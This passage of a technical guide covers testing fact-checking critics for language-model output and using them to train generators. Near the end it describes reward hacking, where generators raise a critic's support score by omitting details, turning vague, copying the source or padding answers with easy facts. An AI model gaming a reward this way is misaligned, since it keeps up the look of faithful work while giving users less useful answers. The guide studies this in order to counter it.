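The changed-rule test is the most direct check for the fault that Huang and colleagues found. Suppose the source gives a trial's enrollment as 412 adults and the claim gives it as "about 400". The claim fails if the rule requires numbers to match exactly, but passes if the rule allows rounding to the nearest hundred. A critic that ignores the rule will give the same verdict both times, so it scores 50% on such pairs if each verdict counts separately. Counting a pair as correct only when both verdicts are right lowers its score to zero, which makes the fault obvious.

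The general tests don't have to cover every ability. Joshi and colleagues found that testing only three of their nine categories (knowledge, maths and the refusal of harmful prompts) led them to the same settings as testing all nine. Tests for a critic that writes explanations should also cover following instructions, because that ability often suffers and matters directly to the critic's users.

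Detecting a small difference between the base and tuned models' scores takes many test questions. If the two models disagree about which answers are right on 10% of 500 questions, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.8 points. A measured loss of 2 points could be chance, so a developer who wants to enforce a 2-point limit needs about 2,000 questions, which reduces the margin to 1.4 points.

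The developer can then discard every version that loses more general ability than the limit allows and keep the best checker among the rest. If none is good enough, an adapter trained at a higher learning rate may be acceptable, provided that the plain base model handles everything except the verdict. The developer needs to repeat the tests whenever the critic is retrained. Singh and colleagues' results suggest also repeating the checking tests when the generator changes, using fresh errors from the new generator.

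## Testing the critic before relying on it

Developers usually compare critics on the LLM-AggreFact benchmark. A good score is a reason to try a critic, but a developer needs further tests before relying on it. The score can't show how many of the critic's flags will be right on, say, a hospital's discharge letters, or whether the critic uses the evidence at all.

### LLM-AggreFact in November 2026

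The test portion contains 29,320 claims, each paired with a document. The claims include summaries of news and dialogue, answers that language models wrote from retrieved pages, and Wikipedia sentences with their references. The leaderboard calculates balanced accuracy for each of the eleven datasets and averages the results. RAGTruth has 16,371 claims and WiCE has 358, so one WiCE claim affects the average about 46 times as much as one RAGTruth claim.

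A critic's score can change by several points depending on the averaging method and the claims tested. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026) tested Jev on 495 claims from the benchmark's development portion. Its balanced accuracy was 73.3% averaged over the datasets and 79.3% with all the claims pooled. On the full test portion, its average over the datasets was 78.7%. Two critics' scores are therefore comparable only if both were tested on the same claims and scored in the same way.

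The table shows the five leading published systems in mid-November 2026, all typed decision models, and GauntletScore, the checking system that Hobbs and Hinson sell. The last two columns give results on two of the eleven datasets.

| System | Average | AggreFact-CNN | WiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.51% | 76.5% | 81.9% |
| nimble-v4-max (Bespoke Labs) | 79.5% | 67.6% | 87.1% |
| Clef (Cloudflare) | 79.0% | 67.3% | 85.8% |
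| Decider v1.2 (Perplexity) | 78.7% | 65.5% | 87.1% |
| Jev 1.13.0 (TypeSafe) | 78.7% | 67.2% | 83.9% |
| d1-ultra (Liquid AI) | 78.5% | 63.9% | 82.7% |

The five published systems score within one point of one another. The leaderboard gives no confidence intervals, but Hobbs and Hinson calculated one for GauntletScore, from 78.47% to 80.53%. That range includes the average of every published system in the table, so their order could easily be due to chance.

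GauntletScore combines three models. Two commercial typed models, Readers A and B, read every claim. Reader C, a general frontier model, also reads a claim unless A and B are both confident that the evidence supports it. The system splits each claim into parts and asks about each part separately. A fixed formula then combines the answers, starting from even odds and limiting how far any one answer can shift them. Evidence against a claim counts only when two readers agree on it. Readers A and B settled 20% of the claims without Reader C, and 98.7% of those verdicts were right.

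Hobbs and Hinson founded the company behind GauntletScore and keep its code, prompts and choice of models secret, so nobody else can rerun the test. But they guarded against tuning the system to the test claims by freezing it before running the first claim, running each claim only once and publishing every verdict.

### Specialised critics against general models

Hobbs and Hinson also tested each reader alone. They gave Reader C a sample of 2,992 test claims, with one plain question about each.

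| System | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.00% |
| Reader A (typed) | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.67% |
| Reader B (typed) | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.81% |
| Reader C (general) | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.63% |

GauntletScore scored 0.37 points higher than Reader C, with an interval from −0.66 to 1.37. Reader C, a general model with a single instruction, was therefore about as accurate as GauntletScore, which is built around that same model and two specialised ones.

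Do Rosario and Atef, who work at CustomGPT.ai, found a similar tie between Jev and GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model from OpenAI. Jev scored 0.56 points lower on their 495 claims, with an interval from 5.6 points lower to 4.5 points higher. Astra cost \$8.93 per thousand claims and Jev about \$0.05, a 187-fold difference.

Specialised critics offer similar accuracy to the best general models at a much lower price, and are usually faster, but neither comparison shows that they are more accurate. Tuning clearly improves small models, as FenCE's results show, but mostly lets them catch up with larger ones. Both comparisons may understate how accurate general models can be. Do Rosario and Atef's prompt told Astra to give no reasoning in its answer, and on 407 of the 495 claims it did no internal reasoning either. Astra gained only 0.3 points at a higher reasoning setting, but they didn't try a prompt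 that encouraged reasoning.

Jev and Astra have similar averages, but Jev accepted 46 of the 198 unsupported claims and Astra accepted 28. The readers in the table show the same difference, with the typed models more lenient and the general model stricter. Someone who chose between them by balanced accuracy alone could easily get a critic that accepts many more unsupported claims than expected.

### How many flags are right

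A reviewer who works through a critic's flags will want to know how many of them are real errors. That depends on how common errors are as well as on the critic. Let $\pi$ be the share of claims that are unsupported, $c$ the share of those that the critic catches, and $a$ the share of supported claims that it accepts. The share of its flags that are right is

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\pi c}{\pi c + (1-\pi)(1-a)}$$

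RAGTruth, the largest dataset in the benchmark, has 15,102 supported claims and 1,269 unsupported ones. Reader A accepted 92.7% of the supported claims and caught 78.9% of the unsupported ones. GauntletScore accepted 84.9% and caught 90.8%. These rates give the following counts.

| | Reader A | GauntletScore |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 1,001 | 1,152 |
| Errors missed | 268 | 117 |
| False alarms | 1,102 | 2,280 |
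| Share of flags that are right | 48% | 34% |
| Balanced accuracy | 85.8% | 87.8% |

GauntletScore has higher balanced accuracy than Reader A, but two thirds of its flags are false alarms. It catches 151 more errors but raises 1,178 more false alarms, nearly eight for each extra error caught.

The share of a critic's flags that are correct depends on the proportion of claims that are unsupported. If half of the claims were unsupported and Reader A's two rates stayed the same, 92% of its flags would be correct. If only 1% were unsupported, 10% would be correct. Many test sets contain far more errors than a good generator makes, so the share of correct flags is usually higher on a test set than it would be in use.

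### Setting the threshold

A critic that returns a probability needs a threshold below which it flags a claim. The right threshold depends on how much worse a missed error is than a false alarm. Suppose the critic gives a claim a probability $q$ of being supported, a missed error costs $C_{\text{miss}}$ and a false alarm costs $C_{\text{false}}$. Accepting the claim has an expected cost of $(1-q)\,C_{\text{miss}}$, and flagging it has an expected cost of $q\,C_{\text{false}}$. The critic should accept the claim when

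$$q \ge \frac{C_{\text{miss}}}{C_{\text{miss}} + C_{\text{false}}}$$

If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. If a missed drug dose is 20 times as harmful as wasting minutes of a reviewer's time, the threshold is 20/21, or about 0.95.

This rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports that Jev's stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 7 to 12 percentage points on LLM-AggreFact and similar data. That is too much for a threshold of 0.95. If only 87% of the claims given a probability of 0.95 are supported, accepting one does as much expected harm as 0.13 × 20 = 2.6 false alarms, while flagging it does as much as 0.87.

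A change in the error rate also makes the critic's probabilities wrong. Suppose a developer adjusted them on a sample in which half of the claims were unsupported, but in use only 5% are. In the sample, a claim with a 0.80 probability of being supported has odds of 4 to 1. In use, supported claims outnumber unsupported ones by 19 to 1, so the odds become 76 to 1 and the probability 0.99. This correction assumes that the kinds of error are the same in the sample and in use.

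A safer way to choose the threshold is to try several on labelled claims from real use and pick the one with the lowest total cost. The total is the number of missed errors times $C_{\text{miss}}$ plus the number of false alarms times $C_{\text{false}}$. Two critics can be compared the same way. On RAGTruth, GauntletScore is the better choice if a missed error costs more than 7.8 times as much as a false alarm, and Reader A is better otherwise.

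Choosing by balanced accuracy also implicitly sets how much a missed error counts relative to a false alarm. RAGTruth has 11.9 supported claims for every unsupported one, so a missed error there lowers the score as much as 11.9 false alarms. In WiCE, where most claims are unsupported, a missed error lowers the score less than half as much as a false alarm.

The developer has to measure the critic's performance on claims that weren't used to choose the threshold. Do Rosario and Atef's system for passing Jev's uncertain claims to Astra scored 75.8% when they chose the threshold on the same claims they scored, but 74.1% when they chose it on other claims. That 1.7-point difference is larger than the gap between the first and fifth systems on the leaderboard.

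### One wrong detail or a fair paraphrase

AggreFact-CNN pairs whole news articles with summaries of several sentences, and most of its faulty summaries are right except for one detail. A critic that judges the summary as a whole can easily miss the error because the correct sentences can outweigh it. The leading typed models score between 63.9% and 67.8% on AggreFact-CNN, about ten points below GauntletScore.

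GauntletScore got 15 summaries right that Reader A got wrong. Hobbs and Hinson attribute eight of these to GauntletScore reading the summary one sentence at a time, which isolated the wrong detail, such as two sides swapped or a wrong time. MiniCheck's developers found that splitting single sentences into smaller claims barely changed accuracy, but splitting a long summary into sentences seems to be more useful. Reader C did nearly as well without splitting them, scoring 75.0% on the sampled summaries against GauntletScore's 77.1%. The evidence is thin, since there are only 57 faulty summaries and AI agents, not people, sorted the errors.

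Looking harder for faults led GauntletScore to reject more supported claims on WiCE, where Wikipedia sentences often rephrase their references. It accepted 71% of the supported claims, compared with 88% for Reader A. In a sample of its errors, it had mostly rejected a fair paraphrase or refused to accept a claim over a trivial missing detail. One of its rules compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source. Over the whole benchmark, that rule caught 29 unsupported claims and rejected 107 supported ones.

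*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) found similar problems in five other automatic checkers. They were biased against text that heavily paraphrased the source or drew on distant parts of it. They also often disagreed with one another and misjudged the overall quality of systems. If a developer used such a checker to compare two generators, the checker could favour the one that copied more from the source.

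Sometimes the critic and the annotators apply different standards. Pavlíček and colleagues gave several models the claim that two named men had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentences but didn't name the men. The smallest Qwen model accepted the claim, as the annotators had, while a larger Qwen model and a Google model called it unverified. The prompt had asked for evidence of the whole claim, so the larger models followed it more literally than the annotators did. Before testing, the developer has to decide whether a claim should fail when the evidence doesn't confirm a name, and then give the critic and the annotators the same rule.

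### Errors in the test labels

Some apparent mistakes by critics are mistakes in the labels. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, audited 1,749 examples from the eleven datasets in LLM-AggreFact and three others. They had first removed statements that nobody could check on their own, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", and then looked for doubtful labels in three steps:

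1. Four language models judged every example and explained their verdicts. For 40% of the examples, at least one model disagreed with the human label.
2. Another model rated these explanations on whether they covered the whole claim, fitted the verdict and reasoned soundly. Seo and colleagues kept the 344 examples with an explanation that passed on all three counts.
3. Two people read each remaining example and decided whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether the case was debatable.

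Seo and colleagues found that 117 of the 344 labels were wrong and 159 were ambiguous. The models were clearly wrong in the other 68 cases. The wrong and ambiguous labels make up 16% of the 1,749 examples, but Seo and colleagues warn against applying that figure to the full datasets, because they had filtered the examples and balanced the labels.

Missing context caused 38% of the ambiguous cases, for instance when a claim has a full name and the document has only part of it. Wording that could be read in several ways caused 30%. In another 20%, the verdict depended on facts the document didn't state, such as whether the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. About 10% depended on rounding, as when the document has 1000.3 and the claim has 1000. A developer can settle many of these cases by writing a rule in advance.

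The 68 real model errors show which kinds of error to include in a test. The model overlooked a fine detail of the claim in 47% of them, misread the evidence in 37%, overgeneralised in 9%, and made a numerical mistake in 7%.

Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels to make a cleaner test set, ClearFacts, and moved the ambiguous examples to a second set, GrayFacts. After the cleaning, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck fell from second to fifth of nine models, while OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. Part of this change may come from the method. The audit looked only at labels that a general language model had disputed convincingly, so it would miss wrong labels that such models agreed with. The ranking excludes the four models that found the disputed labels, but similar models could still benefit. The very low scores on GrayFacts, such as 9.4 for o1, mean little because every example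 in it is one where a model had disagreed with the label.

The audit also casts doubt on the results for AggreFact-CNN, where it reduced the number of sampled claims labeled unsupported from 47 to 21. If a similar share of labels in the full dataset is doubtful, some of the 57 "faulty" summaries behind GauntletScore's largest lead may not be faulty. In the ExpertQA sample, the number fell from 50 to 29, so bad labels may also partly explain why every leading system scores only about 60% on that dataset.

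When Seo and colleagues added nine worked examples to the prompt, almost every general model scored higher on ClearFacts. The macro-F1 score rose from 85.4 to 88.7 for o1 and from 67.2 to 73.9 for the small Llama-3.1-8B. Four other sets of examples gave nearly the same results. A developer who compares a tuned critic with a general model should therefore include examples in the general model's prompt.

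MiniCheck was weakest on claims that combine several facts, so Seo and colleagues built a critic called ClearCheck to handle such claims. To create training data, they started with a fact from a Wikipedia article, such as "computers can execute programs". They then generated a follow-up question, such as what a program is, and answered it from another article. After several rounds, a model wrote a claim that needed all the articles to support it. They made unsupported versions by removing some of the articles or changing a detail. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 25,200 of these examples and 57,000 from ANLI.

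ClearCheck scored 83.8 on ClearFacts, compared with 81.1 for a version trained only on the ANLI examples and 81.2 for MiniCheck. Most of the gain came from the two datasets with the most complex claims, where it improved by 7.5 and 5.4 points. It still scored about five points below o1 with worked examples. ClearCheck was trained on both written reasoning and direct answers. A version trained only on direct answers scored 80.9, so training on reasoning seems to have improved ClearCheck's verdicts even when it didn't write out its reasoning.

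### Whether the critic uses the evidence

A critic can give the right verdict without using the source. If the claim is that Paris is the capital of France, a language model can rely on memory and call the claim supported, whatever the document says. Tests with true claims and accurate sources can't detect this, because memory and evidence lead to the same verdict.

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, tested for it by removing the evidence. The model reads a claim and a numbered list of sentences, gives a verdict and cites the sentences it relied on. They delete those sentences and ask again, and repeat this for four rounds. Once the evidence has gone, a critic should answer that there isn't enough information. If $a_0$ is its accuracy with all the sentences and $a_1$ its accuracy against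 the same labels after the first deletion, its immediate sensitivity is

$$\text{immediate sensitivity} = 1 - \frac{a_1}{a_0}$$

Scores range from 0% for a critic that never changes its verdict to 100% for one that always does. The table shows three versions of Llama-3.1-8B on FEVER, a set of claims about Wikipedia articles.

| Version | Accuracy | Immediate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 83.1% | 43.8% |
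| Ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2% | 10.8% |
| REAL | 95.7% | 99.1% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model much more accurate but much less dependent on its evidence. It kept about 89% of its correct verdicts when the sentences it had cited were removed, and still did after four rounds. Deng and colleagues attribute this to knowledge from the model's original training.

A simpler explanation for at least part of this is that the data left out claims labelled "not enough information", so ordinary fine-tuning never showed the model an example where that was the right answer. It may have learned to always choose one of the other two verdicts. Some of the remaining sentences may also have supported the claim, since FEVER's annotators didn't mark all the evidence. Unless leftover evidence explains the result, the fault is serious for users whatever its cause, because the critic gives a confident verdict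 with nothing to base it on.

REAL, their own training method, addresses the fault by showing the model each claim twice, once with the evidence and the right verdict, and once without the evidence and with the answer "not enough information". MiniCheck's constructed data follow much the same idea. REAL's effect carried over to three datasets the model hadn't been trained on, where immediate sensitivity was between 92% and 96%. On one of these, about climate change, accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 84.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. A model that relies more on the evidence can therefore give fewer correct answers, though some of the extra correct answers after ordinary fine-tuning may have come from memory.

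Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the evidence for 300 claims with passages that annotators had collected for other claims on similar topics. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model still gave a definite verdict on 43 claims (14%), and the 27-billion-parameter one on 21 (7%). Most of these verdicts matched the human label, so the models may have used knowledge from training, or some of the passages may have happened to be relevant.

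Checking that a quotation is real doesn't prevent such errors. Their quotation-based system gave definite verdicts on 38 claims when the smaller model filled every role. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The system rejected it by quoting a passage about a prank website called React 365, which had only the number in common with the claim.

A harder case is a source that contradicts the answer the model gives without evidence. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) had seven language models judge claims several times without evidence, and counted a model as confident if its answer was the same every time. When a model was confidently wrong, accurate evidence corrected its verdict only 25% to 44% of the time, depending on the model.

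Sun and colleagues also gave the models false evidence about claims that the models had judged correctly and confidently. DeepSeek-v3 kept its correct judgment 72% of the time and Llama3-8B 30% of the time. The researchers count this as a success because their task is to determine whether claims are true. For a critic that checks support, it would be an error, like rejecting the 1923 date for the Harbour Bridge when the article gives that date. The model that best resists false evidence may therefore be a poor choice for checking support. Prompting the critic to judge only what the source establishes should reduce the problem, so these rates may overstate how often it would overrule its source.

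### An acceptance test

The best test uses claims from the same documents, generator and kind of request that the critic will be used on. Godbole and Jia recommend checking by hand in the domain of interest. Doing so also provides a private test sample that no outside developer has seen. The answers to LLM-AggreFact are public, so any system on its leaderboard may have trained on them.

The test sample should give enough weight to the most important claims. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had people label 1,913 claims from answers to questions about rumours on Japanese social media. Only a quarter of the claims answered the question directly, and all six models tested checked these claims less accurately than the supporting details. The models also scored lower when they had to find the evidence in longer sources or in several sources,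 and four open models did worse when they saw the question and the full answer as well as the claim. The developer should therefore test the critic with exactly the input it will have in use, and report results for the most important claims separately.

People have to label the sample without seeing the critic's verdicts, and at least two should judge each claim to identify ambiguous ones. These belong in a separate group, with a note on what rule would settle them. Labelling can be expensive. Niwa and colleagues' labels cost about \$7.50 per claim, although their annotators had to look for evidence in as many as ten web pages.

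Errors are rare, so the catch rate is the hardest number to measure. If a critic catches 80% of errors, a sample with 57 errors gives a margin of error of about 10 points, and 250 errors reduce it to 5. When 5% of claims are unsupported, finding 250 errors means labelling about 5,000 randomly chosen claims.

A method that requires less labeling is to run the critic first and sample its flagged and accepted claims separately. Suppose it flags 800 of 10,000 claims. Annotators label 200 of the flagged claims and find 110 real errors, so the 800 flags contain about 440. They also label 400 of the 9,200 accepted claims and find 6 errors, which suggests that the critic missed about 138. Its estimated catch rate is 440 out of 578, or 76%. Because the estimate of missed errors is based on only 6 examples, the true number could be from about 50 to 300, which puts the catch rate between roughly 60%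 and 90%. If that range is too wide, the best use of the annotators' time is to label more of the accepted claims.

The developer should report the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately, each with its interval, and decide before the test what results would be good enough. The developer should preferably compare the requirement with the unfavourable end of the interval rather than with the estimate. Errors tend to cluster within documents, so intervals that treat claims from the same document as independent will be too narrow. Resampling whole documents avoids this. The developer should also test a general model, given a few worked examples, on the same claims to find out how much better or worse the specialised critic is.

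The evidence-removal test needs only supported claims that the critic has accepted:

- Delete the sentences that support the claim and have a person confirm that nothing else in the source does. The critic should change its verdict to unverified.
- Change the relevant detail in the source, for example from 412 adults to 214, and leave the claim alone. The critic should now call the claim contradicted.
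- Replace the source with one about a similar subject. The critic should call the claim unverified.

Some of the claims should be well-known facts, because the critic is most likely to rely on memory for those. A hundred claims should be enough to reveal a fault as large as the one Deng and colleagues found. Changing the order of the source passages is another easy check. For 8% of the claims in Pavlíček and colleagues' tests, reordering the passages and taking the majority of five verdicts changed whether the 9-billion-parameter model was right, so smaller differences between two critics may not be meaningful.

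Finally, the test should include errors from a newer generator than the ones in the critic's training data. AlignScore fell to about chance on FaithBench's newer and deliberately difficult summaries, so a critic's good results on old errors don't show that it will catch new ones. Tamber and colleagues suggest reusing earlier labels when the generator changes. Their method, FaithJudge, gives a language model other summaries of the same article, with the errors people marked in them, and asks it to judge the new summary. This worked better than existing automatic checkers on FaithBench. People should still label some of the new summaries, because a new generator may make a kind of mistake that isn't in the earlier examples.

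## Using the critic's feedback to improve the generator

A developer with a reliable critic can use it to choose which answers reach the user, guide revisions, sort drafts into better and worse training examples, or supply the reward in reinforcement learning. These uses require different things from the critic and add different amounts of work.

| Use | What the critic has to supply | Extra work for each answer |
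|---|---|---|
| Blocking or selecting answers | A score | One check per draft |
| Revising answers | A written critique | A check, a critique and a rewrite |
| Building preference pairs | A score to rank drafts, and a critique if the developer also wants corrected drafts | None once training ends |
| Rewarding the generator | A score | None once training ends |

Blocking and selecting don't change the generator's weights, so they can't make its writing worse. In selecting, the generator writes several drafts and the system shows the user the one with the highest score. This fails if every draft has an error. It is also riskier with hundreds of drafts than with a handful, because a larger set is more likely to include a bad draft that the critic scores too highly. Suppose one draft in 100 contains an error but scores higher than any sound draft. A user who receives a single draft has a 1%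 chance of seeing such an error, but the top-scoring draft out of 100 would contain one 63% of the time ($1 - 0.99^{100}$). *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives a real example from mathematical reasoning, in which a long, step-by-step answer scored in the top 0.2% but was wrong.

### Revising with a critique

Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback*, divide revision among three models. They call the method DCR, for detect, critique and refine:

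1. MiniCheck reads each sentence of the answer with the source and flags the ones with errors. If it flags none, the answer stays as it is.
2. A second model takes each flagged sentence, names the wrong words, explains the error and suggests a fix.
3. A third model receives all the critiques together and edits the answer, changing as little as possible.

They fine-tuned two copies of Llama-3-8B for the second and third jobs, using critiques and revisions that GPT-4 had written. They then compared DCR with simpler methods on 267 short summaries of interviews, about 57% of which had no errors before revision. GPT-4 scored each summary from 1 to 5 before and after revision, and also compared the two versions directly.

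| Method | Average gain in score | Summaries improved |
|---|---|---|
| Revise in one step | 0.20 | 11% |
| Critique every sentence, then revise | 0.04 | 1% |
| Detect errors, then revise without a critique | 0.19 | 9% |
| DCR | 0.33 | 17% |

Critiquing without a detector failed because the tuned critic had learned to write "no error" almost every time. It did so for 99% of the sentences in which human annotators had found an error, although half of its training sentences were faulty. This was probably because "no error" was by far the most common single output in training, while every real critique was different. In DCR, where MiniCheck detected the faulty sentences and the critic trained only on faulty sentences, the critiques named the same error as the annotators 58% of the time.

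Using a separate detector helped GPT-4 much less. GPT-4 improved 25% of the summaries when it critiqued every sentence itself before revising, and 21% with DCR. When it critiqued every sentence, it also found 76% of the errors that people had found. This fell to 61% when MiniCheck chose the sentences, because GPT-4 was not given the sentences whose errors MiniCheck had missed. A separate detector is therefore most useful when the model writing the critiques is small. If that model is itself good at detecting errors, it should also check the sentences the detector did not flag.

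A written critique helps with revision. When Wadhwa and colleagues trained the critic only to mark the wrong words, the gain in score from an untuned Llama-3's revisions fell from 0.39 to 0.19. The reviser also has to be able to use the advice. In 50 summaries checked by hand, the tuned Llama-3 carried out 96% of the suggestions and a tuned Llama-2 only 69%. On a second set of longer answers, DCR with the Llama-2 models improved 7% of the answers and made 9% worse.

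The critic used to evaluate revisions should be different from the one that prompted them. DCR raised the share of interview summaries that passed MiniCheck by 22 percentage points, while GPT-4 rated 17% of summaries as improved. Part of that difference may come from edits that passed MiniCheck without correcting anything.

### From corrected drafts to preference pairs

Revision has to be paid for with every answer. Xie and colleagues instead used FenCE to correct a generator's drafts once and then trained the generator to prefer the better versions. Their recipe for writing biographies has six steps:

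1. Llama3-8B writes several drafts about each of 400 people.
2. A larger Llama model splits each passage into claims, three search tools look for evidence, and FenCE gives every claim a verdict and a critique.
3. For each claim that FenCE rejects, the system asks the generator, without any evidence, whether the claim is true, false or unknown. If the answer is "unknown", the generator deletes the claim. Otherwise it corrects the claim with the help of the critique.
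4. The generator continues from the corrected passage, so that an early error doesn't lead to later ones.
5. FenCE scores every original and corrected draft by its share of correct facts.
6. The generator trains on the best drafts by supervised fine-tuning, then on pairs of better and worse drafts.

The third step keeps facts that the generator can't reliably recall out of its training data. Suppose a draft gives the wrong birthplace for an obscure footballer. Training on the corrected town would teach the generator to name birthplaces for other obscure footballers, and most of its answers would be guesses. Xie and colleagues cite earlier research in which training on poorly recalled facts led to more hallucination.

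The last step uses *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For each draft $y$, it measures how much training has changed the draft's probability:

$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Given the prompt, the generator in training gives the draft the probability $\pi(y)$, and a frozen copy from the end of supervised fine-tuning gives it $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Training then maximises the average, over all the pairs, of

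$$\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(\text{preferred draft}) - \Delta(\text{rejected draft})]\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how much a change in probability affects its output. At the start the two models are identical, so $\sigma$ outputs 0.5. If training doubles the probability of the preferred draft and halves that of the rejected one, the output rises to about 0.53 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

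The share of correct facts in biographies of 100 new people rose from 50.96% to 65.41%. The average biography went from 17.8 correct facts and 17.2 errors to 20.4 correct facts and 10.8 errors, so the generator didn't improve just by writing less. The same training without any corrected drafts reached 60.89%. Correcting every rejected claim raised this to 64.37%. Deleting the unknown ones instead of correcting them raised it to 65.41%, but this last gain is small enough that it could be due to chance.

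The trained generator wrote less about little-known people, refused more often to write about them, and wrote more about famous ones. This makes sense for a model that writes from memory. A summariser is given the facts, so a developer could skip the "unknown" test and correct every claim from the source, in which case refusals would be a fault.

### An entailment score as the reward

Preference pairs come from a fixed collection of drafts. In reinforcement learning, the critic also scores the new summaries that the generator writes as it changes. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, did this with T5, a Google model that had already learned to summarise BBC articles in one sentence. An entailment classifier read the article and the finished summary, and supplied the reward. For each token $t_n$,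 the total reward was

$$r_n = (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{entail}} + \alpha \log \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(t_n)}{\pi(t_n)}$$

The entailment reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that the article supports the summary. The generator receives it only at the last token. The second term keeps the generator close to the starting model by penalising tokens that have become more likely. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, a token whose probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the total reward by 0.16. Raising the classifier's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.53, so four tokens with that penalty would outweigh the gain.

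Three people rated each of 100 summaries from each version of the largest model. The last two rows of the table show automatic measurements on the full test set.

| | Starting model | Trained, $\alpha = 0.2$ | Trained, $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Contains the important points | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Concise | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
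| Understandable | 99.0% | 98.0% | 98.7% |
| Accepted by the classifier | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

The weaker penalty gave better results on nearly everything, although that version also sampled its words more randomly, so $\alpha$ may not explain all of the improvement. The summaries became shorter, yet people found them more informative and no harder to understand. This may not happen with a current generator. T5 had learned from the BBC's own introductory sentences, and raters found that the articles supported only 23.6% of these. Its summaries therefore had a lot of unsupported detail to remove, whereas shortening the summaries of a generator that makes few errors would be more likely to remove something useful.

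The classifier accepted more summaries than people did, by about 37 points before training and 38 after training with the weaker penalty, so training on its scores doesn't seem to have widened the gap much. Roit and colleagues looked at 39 summaries that most raters had called unsupported. In 28, the fault was a small addition such as a name, number or job title. The classifier had accepted most of these, and training can't remove errors that the critic misses. One summary, for example, called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador when the article never gave his job.

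### How a generator exploits a critic

A generator can raise its support score without becoming more useful. The earlier summary of the drug trial scored 0.6 because three of its five claims were supported. The generator could score 1 by writing only "The trial enrolled 412 adults", or something vague like "Some adults took part in a trial, and a few withdrew". It could also copy a sentence from the report, which is the easiest kind of support for a critic to recognise.

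During training, the summaries from the smallest of Roit and colleagues' models, which had 220 million parameters, shrank to half the length of the BBC's sentences. Summaries from the two larger models, trained with the same settings, changed length only slightly. Even in a larger model, leaving something out was the most common way to pass the classifier's check. Of 60 summaries whose verdict changed during training, nearly always for the better, 27 had dropped a detail, such as the reason for an arrest.

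**Vagueness** accounted for another 13 of the 60. In one, the generator first wrote that two astronauts had "landed in Florida", but later in training wrote only that they had "returned to Earth". The critic accepts the vaguer version whether the change removes a detail the article never mentions, which is an improvement, or one that it does mention, which is a loss.

Copying was a minor problem in that experiment. The share of summary words that also appeared in the article rose from 69% to 75%, but the copied stretches stayed short. The training method may affect copying more than the critic does. In *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B by supervised fine-tuning on the most faithful of 13 models' summaries. Its score for using new wording fell from 0.70 to 0.56. Fine-tuning on human summaries lowered it further, to 0.52,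 so selecting for faithfulness wasn't the main cause. DPO left the score almost unchanged, at 0.69. Song and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning encourages copying because it gives the model only one acceptable summary for each document. Several critics penalise paraphrase, which would encourage copying with any training method.

A generator can also **pad its answer** with facts that are easy to get right. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) rewarded a model only for the share of its claims that were correct. This share rose by 24.7 points and the answers became more detailed, but a judge preferred them to the original model's only 43.5% of the time because some of the facts had little to do with the question. When the reward also covered relevance, the judge preferred the new answers 54.4% of the time, and the share of correct claims was still 23.1 points higher than the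 original model's.

### Why precision needs coverage

A summary's *precision* is the share of its claims that have support. Its *coverage*, or recall, is the share of the important facts that it includes. Coverage is hard to measure because someone has to list those facts first. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) avoids this problem by using Formula 1 racing, where timing data supply a full list of facts for each decision, such as when a driver stopped for tyres and how much time the stop gained.

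Six models explained such decisions in English, Spanish and Portuguese. In Portuguese, grok-4.3 had the highest precision, 0.89, but covered only 0.46 of the facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a precision of 0.82 and covered 0.84. Santillana combines the two with the harmonic mean,

$$\text{combined score} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{coverage}}{\text{precision} + \text{coverage}}$$

which is low if either number is low. Claude came first with 0.83, and grok came last with 0.61. In English, however, grok covered 0.84 of the facts and had the best combined score of the six, so it isn't terse in every language.

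The same calculation gives different scores to the versions of the trial summary. Suppose the important facts are the enrolment, the two pain results and the withdrawals from the placebo group. The sentence about 412 adults has perfect precision but covers only one of the four facts, so its combined score is 0.4. The original summary, with its two bad claims, covers three facts and scores 0.67. Correcting the withdrawals and deleting the claim about approval raises the score to 1. The list of important facts has to be specific, or "a few withdrew" will count as covering the withdrawals.

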